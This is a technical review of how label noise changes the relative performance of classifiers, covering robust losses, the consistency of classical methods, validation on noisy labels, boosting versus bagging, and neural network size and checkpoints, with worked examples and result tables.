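With noisy labels, cross-entropy is lower for the model that makes more mistakes, because A incurs a large loss each time it confidently contradicts a wrong label. A third model that gave the true class a probability of 0.7 on every example would have the lowest cross-entropy of the three and make no mistakes. Cross-entropy therefore misranks models when the set of possible models is limited, or when the sample is small enough for a network to lower its loss by memorising the wrong labels. Boosting with convex losses has a similar weakness.

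A symmetric loss gives less protection when the errors depend on the true class. The guarantee then also requires the best classifier to have zero loss on clean data (Zhang and Sabuncu, *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, 2018).

Symmetric losses are also hard to train with. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) describes their convergence on complicated data sets as extremely slow. The gradient explains why, since it determines how strongly an example changes the network. If u is the probability the network gives an example's label, the gradient with respect to the label's score has size 1 − u for cross-entropy and 2u(1 − u) for absolute error. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each a probability of about 0.01, so the gradients are 0.99 and 0.02. With absolute error, examples whose labels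 have a low predicted probability barely change the network, and early in training these include most of the correctly labelled examples.

Several methods are designed to avoid this. Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy lies between cross-entropy and absolute error. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews another approach, which makes a loss symmetric by dividing it by its sum over all classes. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general procedure for making asymmetric losses symmetric.

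Chen and colleagues compared ordinary and generalized cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained the same network each time, with symmetric noise, and measured these accuracies on clean test images at the end of training.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, generalized | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, generalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
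| 20% | 86.30% | 95.02% | 70.61% | 70.95% |
| 40% | 74.18% | 92.72% | 55.96% | 55.32% |
| 60% | 59.15% | 86.99% | 38.25% | 20.21% |

With ten classes, the robust loss leads at every noise rate, and its lead grows with the noise rate. With a hundred classes, the two losses are nearly tied at 20% and 40% noise, but at 60% the robust loss is 18 points behind. In that last case, the network probably never learned the task properly. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because even the best checkpoint chosen on a noisy validation set reached only 24.22%.

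### Which classical methods still reach the best error

A learner is consistent if its error on correct test data approaches the lowest achievable error as the training sample grows. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) asked which of three methods for two-class problems remain consistent when the training labels are noisy. The k-nearest-neighbour method gives a new example the most common label among the k training examples closest to it. The support vector machine (SVM) they studied can draw curved boundaries. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) treats the two classes as normally distributed clouds of points with the same shape, and calculates a straight boundary from the clouds' estimated sizes, centres and spread.

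Let p(x) be the probability that an example with features x belongs to class 1, and p̃(x) the probability that its noisy label is 1. Under symmetric noise,

2p̃(x) − 1 = (1 − 2ε)·(2p(x) − 1).

The noise moves the probability towards one half but, if ε < 1/2, never past it, so the more common label around each point is still the right one. Nearest neighbours therefore remains consistent if k grows with the sample size, but more slowly. The SVM also remains consistent if the features are bounded and its penalty on complicated boundaries shrinks at a suitable rate. Cannings et al. extend both results to errors that depend on the class or the features, as long as these errors don't change which class is the better guess at any point.

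Random label errors usually make linear discriminant analysis (LDA) inconsistent, because each labelled group then mixes points from both true classes and the estimates of size, centre and spread are wrong. The resulting boundary has the right direction but the wrong position. If the two classes are equally common, the estimation errors cancel and LDA stays consistent. With unequal classes, the errors cancel only at one particular distance between the classes.

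In one simulation by Cannings and colleagues, class 0 makes up 90% of the data and class 1 makes up 10%, the centres are two standard deviations apart, and 30% of the training labels are wrong. The lowest achievable error is 7.0%. With clean labels, LDA did especially well, as expected, because the data have exactly the form it assumes. With noisy labels, their formula shows that LDA's error approaches about 8.6% as the amount of data grows. The boundary moves away from the larger class, so LDA misclassifies about 84% of class 1, compared with 54% for the best possible boundary. The error of nearest neighbours still approaches 7.0%, so with enough data it must fall below LDA's, reversing the clean ranking.

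In the comparison by Sáez and his co-authors, the SVM lost more accuracy than a decision tree at 10% noise. This is compatible with the consistency result, which describes the limit of unlimited data with settings that change as the sample grows. Sáez's group used fixed settings on ordinary data sets. Two consistent learners can also approach the same limit at different speeds.

Label noise can even improve a classifier. With five features and 10% symmetric noise, the theory predicts that the excess error of nearest neighbours (the error above the lowest achievable) rises by 22%. For one kind of noise that depends on the features, it predicts a fall of 8%. Classes overlap near the boundary, so a correct label there often differs from the more likely class. The feature-dependent noise makes labels match the more likely class more often.

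### When ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

If noise leaves the best guess unchanged almost everywhere, a learner may not need special treatment for it. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved a version of this for errors that may depend on both the class and the features. They start from relative signal strength, which measures how much information the noisy labels keep at each input. For each class, they divide the most probable noisy label's lead in probability over that class by the most probable true label's lead over the same class. The relative signal strength is the smallest of these ratios. If an example certainly belongs to class 2 and its label is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the ratios for classes 1 and 3 are 0.3 and 0.5, so the strength is 0.3. If the noise makes a wrong class the most probable label, the strength is zero.

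Suppose the strength exceeds κ on all but a share δ of the inputs. The rule with the fewest errors on n noisy training examples then has an expected excess error of at most about

δ + (1/κ)·√(V/n),

up to constants and logarithms, where V measures how flexible the set of possible rules is. No method of any kind can guarantee much better for all such problems. Its worst-case excess error is at least δ(K − 1)/K plus a term of order (1/κ)·√(1/n).

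The upper bound applies to a learner that minimises the number of errors, which training with cross-entropy does not do directly. The bound also requires the set of rules to contain the best rule for predicting the noisy labels. For a large network, V may be so big that the bound is of little use. Because both bounds describe the worst case, a method designed for noisy labels can still do better on a particular data set.

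Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR photographs whose labels come from human annotators and include their mistakes. They trained only a linear classifier, ignoring the noise, on features from a network that had learned without labels. This gave the best result then known on the CIFAR-N challenge. A linear classifier has few parameters with which to memorise wrong labels, so the result is weak evidence about training a whole network in the same way.

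### Choosing a model with noisy validation labels

People usually choose between models, settings and stopping points by accuracy on a validation set, a group of examples held back from training. If the training labels are noisy, the validation labels are often noisy too. Under symmetric noise, the straight-line formula still applies because the validation labels played no part in the training, so ranking by noisy validation accuracy gives the same order as ranking by clean accuracy, apart from chance variation.

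Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result for errors that depend on the true class. In the table of probabilities T, each class must keep its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one. A perfect classifier must also exist among the candidates. A correct prediction on an example of class i matches the noisy label with probability T_ii, while predicting class j instead matches it with the smaller probability T_ij. Every mistake therefore costs some measured accuracy, so the perfect classifier has the highest measured accuracy, 1 − ε. For any other classifier,

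true error ≤ (1 − ε − measured accuracy) / (smallest gap T_ii − T_ij).

The guarantee covers only the perfect classifier's place at the top, not the order of the classifiers below it. The two classifiers of sick and healthy patients satisfy both the noise conditions and the inequality. In this example, the smallest gap is 0.2 and the highest possible measured accuracy is 80%. A's measured accuracy is 79%, so its true error is at most 5%, and B's is 76%, so its true error is at most 20%. B's true error is actually 4%, lower than A's, so someone choosing by noisy accuracy would pick the worse classifier.

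A finite validation set adds chance error. Chen's group calculate that, with 1,000 noisy examples, a model's measured accuracy exceeds its long-run noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points at most 1% of the time. This precision is enough to spot a bad model but not to separate two models whose noisy accuracies differ by one point.

Early stopping, which keeps the version of a network with the highest validation accuracy during training, works well even when the validation labels are noisy. Chen and colleagues held back 5,000 noisy examples from CIFAR-10 for validation. With 40% symmetric noise, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy had 74.18% accuracy at the end of training, but the version chosen using the noisy labels had 90.09%. Accuracy with generalized cross-entropy hardly changed, from 92.72% to 92.53%, so its lead over ordinary cross-entropy shrank from 18.5 points to 2.4.

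With 30% asymmetric noise, early stopping reversed the order of the two losses. At the end of training, the generalized loss had an accuracy of 91.55% and ordinary cross-entropy 86.75%. With early stopping, cross-entropy had 93.33% and the generalized loss 92.72%. The second gap is small and comes from three runs, but it shows why the stopping rule has to count as part of the learner. The group also tested Clothing1M, a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors. Choosing the stopping point with 14,000 clean labels gave 68.99% accuracy, and choosing it with 14,000 noisy labels gave 69.12%.

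Toner and Storkey compared early stopping on clean and noisy validation labels for six loss functions on ten noisy data sets. In 93% of the sixty combinations, stopping on noisy labels did at least as well as stopping on clean ones, or the uncertainty ranges overlapped. With only three runs per combination, overlapping ranges are weak evidence that the two perform equally well. Early stopping sometimes improved accuracy greatly. On MNIST with symmetric noise, the six losses reached between 32% and 87% accuracy at the end of training, but between 88% and 93% with early stopping on noisy labels.

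On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, all six losses did better without early stopping, and using clean validation labels did not fix this. The rule ended training after ten epochs without improvement, which was probably too soon.

Validation on noisy labels failed badly for decision trees. Toner and Storkey added label noise that confused pairs of classes at a rate of 42%, then chose the depth of a tree by its accuracy on the noisy labels. The chosen tree was 18 percentage points less accurate on clean labels than the best one. For a neural network on the same data, accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on clean labels peaked at almost the same time. Their theory does not explain why networks did so much better, so it is risky to assume that noisy validation will work for other learners. Even for networks, it worked only while the correct class remained the most common label. On MNIST with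 asymmetric noise, early stopping with clean and with noisy validation labels performed alike up to a noise rate of 33%, and the results diverged immediately above that rate.

### Test errors that models can learn

A model can't predict errors that are purely random, but it can learn systematic ones. Toner and Storkey give the example of eight web images labelled "chihuahua", four of which show muffins. A classifier that recognises only the real chihuahuas scores 50% on these labels, while one that has learned to call such muffins chihuahuas scores 100%.

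Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for errors of this kind in ten widely used data sets (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). One was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An algorithm flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, which researchers commonly use for testing, and paid workers confirmed that 2,916 of those flagged had wrong or doubtful labels. For 1,428 of these, most workers agreed on a different class.

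The researchers then scored 34 existing models, all trained on ImageNet's original training labels. Correcting the errors they had found barely changed the models' ranking on the whole test set, but changed it greatly on the 1,428 corrected images alone.

| Model | Original labels | Place of 34 | Corrected labels | Place of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 19.61% | 1 | 66.32% | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch version) | 13.52% | 20 | 73.74% | 2 |
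| ResNet-18 | 6.51% | 34 | 82.42% | 1 |
| AlexNet | 11.06% | 31 | 58.96% | 34 |

If each wrong label had been drawn at random from the other 999 classes, a model would have matched only about 0.1% of them. The network NASNet-large matched almost a fifth. Evidently, either it had learned some of the same mistakes from the training labels, or its designers had reinforced them by choosing settings that scored well on these test labels. Northcutt and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

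The ranking hardly moved because the corrected images made up only 2.9% of those with a usable label. ResNet-18's lead of 16.1 points over NASNet-large on the corrected images contributes less than half a point to the overall comparison. The correction was also incomplete, so the ranking on fully correct labels is still unknown. Experts found label problems in 16% of 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged, which suggests that nearly 20% of all the labels are faulty.

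Smaller networks do not necessarily resist label errors better. AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, all simpler than NASNet-large, took the last three places on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 came second in the version from the software library PyTorch and 28th in the one from Keras, another library, although both have the same architecture. The selection of images may also have favoured some models, since the algorithm used a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and offered the workers that network's best guess as the alternative.

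## Boosting and bagging: a reversal caused by reweighting

Symmetric label noise leaves the correct class as the best guess for every input, but it can still reverse the ranking of learners trained on finite data sets. This is well documented for bagging and boosting, two ways of combining decision trees. Boosting usually does better than bagging when the labels are correct and worse when a modest share of them are wrong.

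### Two ways to combine trees

A decision tree classifies an example by applying a series of tests to its features, such as whether a patient is over 60. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which assigns a class. Trees are unstable, because changing a few training examples can change an early test and everything below it. Ensemble methods use this instability to grow many different trees, then combine their votes. If three trees each misclassify 20% of examples and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote is wrong on 10.4%. The mistakes of real trees are correlated, so the gain is smaller.

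Bagging makes the trees differ by resampling the training set. It draws m examples at random with replacement from a training set of m, grows a tree on them, and repeats this many times. Each sample leaves out 36.8% of the examples on average and includes some of the others more than once. An example with a wrong label appears once per sample on average, like every other example, no matter how often the trees misclassify it.

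AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in 1995, trains its classifiers one after another and gives every example a weight. All the weights start equal and add up to 1. Let e be the total weight of the examples that the newest classifier gets wrong. With two classes, that classifier receives a vote of

α = ½ · ln((1 − e)/e).

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by exp(α) and that of each correctly classified one by exp(−α), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Together, these steps divide the weight of each misclassified example by 2e and that of each correctly classified one by 2(1 − e), so after every update the examples that the newest classifier got wrong hold exactly half of the total weight.

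Suppose one of 100 training examples is mislabelled. Each new classifier has a weighted error of 20% and predicts the true class of that example, which counts as a mistake. The example's weight therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 per round.

| Rounds completed | Weight of the mislabelled example | Weight of an example classified correctly every time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.63% |
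| 2 | 6.3% | 0.39% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 39.1% | 0.15% |

After four rounds, the mislabelled example has 256 times the weight of an example that every classifier got right. A fifth classifier that disagreed only with the wrong label would have a weighted error of 39%. One that reproduced the wrong label would have a lower error even if it misclassified other examples carrying 38% of the weight. AdaBoost will therefore select a classifier that fits the wrong label, even when it misclassifies many correctly labelled examples.

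### Dietterich's experiment

*An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 1999) compared single C4.5 trees with three kinds of ensemble on 33 data sets: bagging and randomised trees, with 200 trees each, and AdaBoost, with up to 100. Randomised trees all learn from the full training set but choose each split at random from the 20 best candidates. Dietterich counted a win only when a statistical test found a difference at the 5% level, and warned that the test he used for most data sets finds differences too often. Without added noise, AdaBoost beat bagging on eight data sets, lost on one and tied on 24.

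He then added symmetric noise to nine of the data sets, at rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20%. The counts below are wins, losses and ties for the learner named first.

| Labels changed | AdaBoost against bagging | AdaBoost against randomised trees | AdaBoost against a single tree | Bagging against a single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 |
| 5% | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 |
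| 10% | 1–6–2 | 1–5–3 | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 |
| 20% | 0–6–3 | 0–5–4 | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 |

At a noise rate of 5%, which is realistic for ordinary data sets, AdaBoost had already fallen behind bagging. At 20%, it did worse than a single normally trained tree on six of the nine data sets. Bagging did not do worse than a single tree at any noise rate.

Dietterich added the noise before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels were wrong at the same rate as the training labels. Symmetric test errors only shrink the gaps in measured accuracy between trained classifiers, by 40% with two classes and 20% noise, so they would have hidden some of bagging's wins without creating the reversal. He also chose the nine data sets because at least one pair of ensemble methods had differed significantly on them. AdaBoost's 5–0 lead therefore overstates its usual advantage on clean data, as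 the 24 ties in the full set of 33 suggest. This selection could make a lead shrink in a second experiment, but it would not by itself produce a 6–0 deficit.

Dietterich also checked the mechanism directly by tracking the weights of 560 corrupted and 2,240 uncorrupted training examples in "sick", a data set of thyroid patients. The corrupted examples, a fifth of the total, soon held half of the weight, so each weighed on average four times as much as an uncorrupted one. The update rule produces this split if the trees keep misclassifying exactly the corrupted examples. As a result, the individual trees' error on the noisy test labels rose to about 45%, close to random guessing.

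The randomised trees also overtook AdaBoost, although they use no resampling, so AdaBoost's fall does not depend on anything specific to bagging. Bagging did gain an advantage over the randomised trees, winning on five data sets and losing on one at 5% noise, and winning on six and losing on one at 10%. Dietterich's explanation is that each bagged tree omits some of the mislabelled examples, which makes the trees more diverse, whereas each randomised tree is fitted to all of them. He confirmed that the bagged trees became more diverse but did not test the rest of this explanation.

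### Why a gentler loss may not be enough

AdaBoost's weights follow from a loss function. An example's margin, z, is its label (−1 or +1) times the weighted vote of the classifiers. The margin is positive if the vote is correct, and large if the vote is also lopsided. AdaBoost minimises the sum of exp(−z), and an example's weight before rescaling is exp(−z). LogitBoost, a later method, minimises the sum of ln(1 + exp(−z)) instead, which gives an example the weight 1/(1 + exp(z)), never more than 1. At the margins reached after four rounds in the invented training set, the mislabelled example would outweigh the others by a factor of 16 under LogitBoost, compared with 256 under AdaBoost.

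Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that no loss in a large class, however gentle, cures boosting's sensitivity to label noise. The class contains every loss φ(z) that is smooth, convex (its curve never bends downwards) and never increasing, slopes downwards at z = 0, and approaches zero as z grows. AdaBoost, LogitBoost and MadaBoost all use such losses, and MadaBoost's grows only linearly for negative margins. The booster adds base classifiers one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the total loss fastest and giving it the vote that lowers the loss most.

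The theorem shows that for any such loss and any noise rate above 0 and below one half, there is a data set of four examples that the booster can classify perfectly when the labels are correct, but on which it gets two wrong when the labels have random errors at that rate. The data set depends on the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem describes the worst case rather than typical data.

The construction uses two features, x₁ and x₂, and the base classifiers output their values. The learner can only predict the sign of a weighted sum, α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. There are four examples, and the true label of each is positive. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The sign of x₁ alone classifies all four correctly. The table uses LogitBoost's loss, with γ = 0.02 and a 10% chance that any label is wrong.

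| Example | Features | Score, best rule using x₁ alone | Score, lowest loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large margin | (1, 0) | 2.49 | 2.45 |
| Puller | (0.02, 0.10) | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Two penalizers | (0.02, −0.02) | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| Average loss | | 0.587 | 0.561 |

With correct labels, the booster could raise every score by increasing α₁ without limit. With 10% of the labels wrong, the loss on any one example is lowest at a score of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, because raising the score further adds more loss on the wrongly labelled copies than it removes on the others. The large-margin example has a score of α₁, so the noise keeps α₁ near 2.2, which leaves the other three examples with scores close to zero. The booster can still raise α₂ without affecting the large-margin example, and each unit adds 0.10 to the puller's score while subtracting only 0.02 from each penalizer's. At the minimum total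 loss, α₂ is 9.27 and both penalizers are misclassified.

Stopping early does not prevent the failure. Long and Servedio rotate the four points until the bad solution lies along one of the features, and the booster then reaches it in the first round and stays there. They also construct a second data set on which a booster gets nearly half the examples wrong when the sum of its votes is subject to a limit chosen before the data are known. This second result is weaker evidence about noise, because if γ is small enough, the limit makes the loss almost a straight line over the whole range of possible scores, and the same booster then fails on the same examples with correct labels. They leave open whether a limit adjusted to the data could help.

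One experiment tested base classifiers that only answer yes or no, using 100 generated data sets, each with 21 features, 4,000 examples and 10% label noise. Before the noise was added, an equal vote of the 21 features classified every example correctly. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, and 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which use gentler losses. All three did much worse than the equal vote.

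### The part played by the model class

Many later papers summarised the theorem as showing that convex losses fail under noise. *Composite Binary Losses*, a 2009 reply, had raised the question of whether the fragility came from the loss, the algorithm or their combination. In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) point to a third component, the set of models the booster can choose from. They wrote one boosting algorithm that can build weighted sums of features, decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers, and ran it on Long and Servedio's data with four convex losses. The weighted sums failed, as the theorem predicts, but the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions with every loss.

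The four examples show why. Each is positive with probability 0.9 after the noise, so the ideal score is 2.2 for all of them. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives all four the same score, but even a tree with no splits can, because it predicts a constant. More generally, symmetric noise doesn't change the majority class of a leaf that holds enough examples. Long and Servedio had anticipated part of this reply, explaining that earlier proofs of boosting's consistency assume a rich set of models, which lets a booster keep the penalty for every error equally low.

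Two boosters with the same loss can therefore tie on clean data but differ under label noise as much as a perfect classifier and random guessing, purely because one combines features and the other splits on them. This difference doesn't explain Dietterich's results, in which AdaBoost fell behind even though it boosted full C4.5 trees, a very flexible class. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training set covers every possible input, so each leaf has enough examples for its majority label to be right. In a real training set, a deep tree can isolate a single mislabelled example in its own leaf, and reweighting encourages this by increasing that example's weight. Label noise can therefore hurt a flexible model class that can fit the wrong labels, as well as a restricted one that can't express the right scores.

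### Boosters that give up on some examples

Freund's BrownBoost and its successor RobustBoost use non-convex losses. An example's weight follows a bell curve in its margin, so it is high near the decision boundary and falls towards zero for examples that the ensemble misclassifies by a wide margin. The curve narrows as training proceeds, and examples that the booster has failed to fit in effect stop influencing training.

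*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) compared BrownBoost and RobustBoost with AdaBoost and a version of LogitBoost on data like Long and Servedio's. All four made no errors when the training labels were correct. With 10% noise, the error against true labels was 23% for AdaBoost, 22% for the LogitBoost version, 1% for RobustBoost and 0% for BrownBoost. With a wider margin between the classes, AdaBoost's error at the same noise rate was only 2%. Much of the damage from noise therefore depends on how closely the data resemble the worst case.

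AdaBoost and BrownBoost switched ranks on Satimage, a data set of satellite measurements, when labels were corrupted. With 4,504 training examples and the original labels, AdaBoost had an AUC of 98.30 and BrownBoost 97.70. With 20% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost had 96.79 and BrownBoost 97.49. With a quarter of the training data, AdaBoost had 97.64 and BrownBoost 97.70 on the original labels, and BrownBoost led by 1.5 points with the noise.

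The advantage depends on the target error rate, which is the share of training examples the booster is allowed to misclassify. On artificial data with 20% noise, BrownBoost had a 34% error on the true training labels when the target was 18%, and no error when it was 22%. Because users rarely know the noise rate, Cheamanunkul and colleagues obtained the results above by starting the target at zero and raising it whenever training stalled.

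Other remedies do not use a weighted vote. *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) describes a booster that passes examples through a network of base classifiers and provably reaches optimal accuracy under random label noise. *Adaptive Martingale Boosting*, also by Long and Servedio, points out that this guarantee requires base classifiers that themselves tolerate noise. Because such a network divides the training data among its nodes, it suits large data sets better than small ones.

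### Modern gradient boosting

XGBoost and LightGBM, two programs that many people now use for tabular data, do not reweight examples in AdaBoost's way. Like CatBoost, they fit each new tree to correct the current scores. Luo, Quan and Xu (2023), in *Robust-GBDT*, set out the calculation. For each example the program computes the slope g and the curvature h of the loss at the current score, and a leaf then adds

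−(sum of g) / (sum of h + λ)

to the score of every example in it, where λ is a penalty on large corrections. The usual loss is cross-entropy, whose slope has size 1 − u, as in neural networks, and whose curvature is u(1 − u), where u is the label's predicted probability.

If a mislabelled example is alone in a leaf and the model gives its label a probability of 0.01, its slope is 0.99 in size and its curvature is 0.0099. Without a penalty, the leaf would change the score by 100, but with λ = 1 it changes it by 0.98. The programs also don't create leaves whose total curvature is below a threshold. An example's curvature is at most 0.25, so a threshold of 1 rules out leaves with fewer than four examples. These restraints reduce the effect of an isolated wrong label, but many small corrections can still add up. Luo and colleagues regard cross-entropy as the remaining weakness because it has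 no upper limit, and they replace it with non-convex losses. Under these losses, examples whose labels the model strongly contradicts can have negative curvature, so leaves fall below the threshold sooner and splitting ends earlier.

In *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees*, Mazuelas and Álvarez (2025) compared nine boosting methods on eight small two-class data sets, using 100 random splits of each. The test errors of four methods, averaged over the data sets, are below. The XGBoost version uses squared loss. RMBoost, their own method, minimises the worst-case error over a range of distributions close to the training data.

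| Learner | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels | 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% | 23.4% |
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% | 26.9% |
| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% | 26.3% |
| XGBoost, squared loss | 21.4% | 23.3% | 24.3% |

AdaBoost led XGBoost by about three points with correct labels and by one point at 10% noise, but trailed it by more than two and a half points at 20%. The comparison did not include XGBoost with its usual cross-entropy loss. The learners also ran with default settings, so a tuned XGBoost might have been closer to AdaBoost with correct labels.

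Evidence on the commonly used versions of boosting is thinner. Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ITBoost*, report that popular boosters, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, lost accuracy steadily as label noise rose, but they tested noise on only one data set, with untuned settings, in a paper promoting their own method. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025) reports that XGBoost and an older gradient-boosting program, GBM, started with similar accuracy, but XGBoost was far less robust to flipped labels. LightGBM behaved almost exactly like XGBoost. But when the errors were in numerical targets, exploratory analyses in *Robust XGBoosting for Regression* (2026) found LightGBM considerably more vulnerable than XGBoost, even with robust losses. Gradient boosting is therefore too broad a category to have a single place in a ranking.

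The old advice to prefer bagging when labels are noisy does not necessarily apply to modern boosters. In the label-flipping experiments, XGBoost was slightly more robust than a random forest, which is bagging with a random choice of features at each split. CatBoost also kept its lead at moderate noise in the benchmark by Jackson and his co-authors. Modern boosters still lose accuracy when labels are wrong, but these experiments do not establish that they fall behind bagging as early as AdaBoost did, at 5% noise or less.

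## Network size, architecture and pretraining

A deep decision tree can isolate a mislabelled example in its own leaf, and a large neural network can memorise a whole training set of wrong labels. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-authors showed that image networks can fit completely random labels, and that their accuracy on correct test labels falls sharply as the share of wrong training labels rises. Near-perfect training accuracy therefore does not indicate how a network will rank on test data.

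In the same year, Devansh Arpit and co-authors found that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual examples. A possible reason is that correct labels dominate the early weight updates. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, 60% of dog photographs are labelled "dog" and about 4% are given each of the other nine labels. The correct labels push the weights in a common direction, while the wrong ones push in scattered directions and largely cancel out. Once the network fits the correctly labelled photographs, their gradients shrink and most of the remaining push comes from the wrong labels. Test accuracy therefore rises at first, then falls as the network fits the wrong labels.

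### The best checkpoint and the last one

A checkpoint is a copy of a network saved during training. If two learners memorise at different speeds, their ranking can reverse between their best checkpoints and their last ones.

Jiang and colleagues recorded both accuracies on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They trained the same network with several methods, including ordinary training and Mixup, which uses weighted blends of two images and of their labels. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images after training with symmetric noise.

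| Wrong labels | Ordinary, best checkpoint | Mixup, best checkpoint | Ordinary, last checkpoint | Mixup, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.1% | 83.4% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| 5% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 74.0% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 80.9% | 79.9% | 50.5% | 64.6% |
| 80% | 76.1% | 76.1% | 19.7% | 60.0% |

At the last checkpoint the crossing point is 5%, and Mixup's lead grows to 40 points. At the best checkpoint the two methods stay within two points of each other at every noise rate, with ordinary training usually slightly ahead. Someone who reports only last checkpoints would therefore conclude that Mixup is far more robust than the best checkpoints suggest.

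The best-checkpoint figures are somewhat optimistic because Jiang's group used correct labels to choose the checkpoint and the settings. When the noise is symmetric, choosing with noisy validation labels often gives nearly the same checkpoint. The drop from the best checkpoint to the last was much smaller when the wrong labels came from web searches, so the choice of checkpoint matters less there.

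The ranking of two architectures can also change during a single training run. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025), Han, Roy and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and uses attention to relate them. They trained both on CIFAR-10 with 45% pair-flip noise, a kind of asymmetric noise in which all the mislabelled images of a class get the label of one other class. The convolutional network reached high test accuracy in the first few passes through the data, then lost accuracy as it memorised the wrong labels. The transformer improved slowly, levelled off and finished ahead. The comparison covers only one noise rate and comes from a paper promoting a transformer-based method.

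### Size, double descent and the final ascent

When labels are wrong, error does not increase consistently with network size. Smaller networks might be expected to rank higher if memorisation does the damage, because they have less capacity to memorise.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and co-authors described double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows. Classical statistics predicts only the first fall and the rise, because very small models miss real patterns and very large ones fit accidents of the sample. The peak lies near the size at which the model has just enough parameters to fit every training target. At that size there is essentially one way to fit them all, and the fit has to bend sharply to pass through the wrong targets. A larger model can fit the targets exactly in many ways, and training tends to settle on a smoother fit. Label noise raises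 the peak, so a medium-sized network can rank below both a smaller and a larger one.

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* that, with enough label noise, test loss rises again for the widest networks. They call this the final ascent. It is an exception to the double descent curve, which ends by going down and so suggests that the largest network is a safe choice.

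They first derived it for a simple network that predicts a number. The true target is a linear function of d input features with variance 1, and the recorded target adds random noise of variance σ². The network has p hidden units with fixed random weights and trains only its last layer, under a penalty on large weights. Its relative width is γ = p/d. With n training examples, the strength of the noise is

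κ = σ² / (n/d),

so doubling the number of examples halves κ.

When there are many examples per feature, the algebra is short. For each independent direction among the inputs, the network reproduces a share b of the true signal, and it lets through the same share of the noise. Its expected squared error in that direction is

(1 − b)² + κb²,

which is smallest at b = 1/(1 + κ). The share is b = s/(s + λ₀), where λ₀ is the rescaled penalty and s measures how strongly the hidden units respond to that direction. A wider network has a larger s under the same penalty, so b moves towards 1. Without noise, that is ideal. With noise, a wide enough network passes the best value of b and lets too much noise through.

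The following errors are averages over all directions for λ₀ = 1. A network that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

| Relative width γ | Error, κ = 0 | Error, κ = 0.2 | Error, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

With correct targets, every increase in width helps. At κ = 1, the best width is γ ≈ 2, and the widest network does hardly better than predicting zero. The ranking of the networks with γ = 2 and γ = 10 reverses at κ ≈ 0.45. At κ = 0.8, the narrower network performs better, but doubling the data lowers κ to 0.4, where the wider one performs better.

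When the penalty λ₀ is 0, the noise adds κ·min(γ, 1) to the error. This term stops growing at γ = 1, so all wider networks perform alike and there is no final ascent. A stronger penalty produces a final ascent by lowering the error at intermediate widths.

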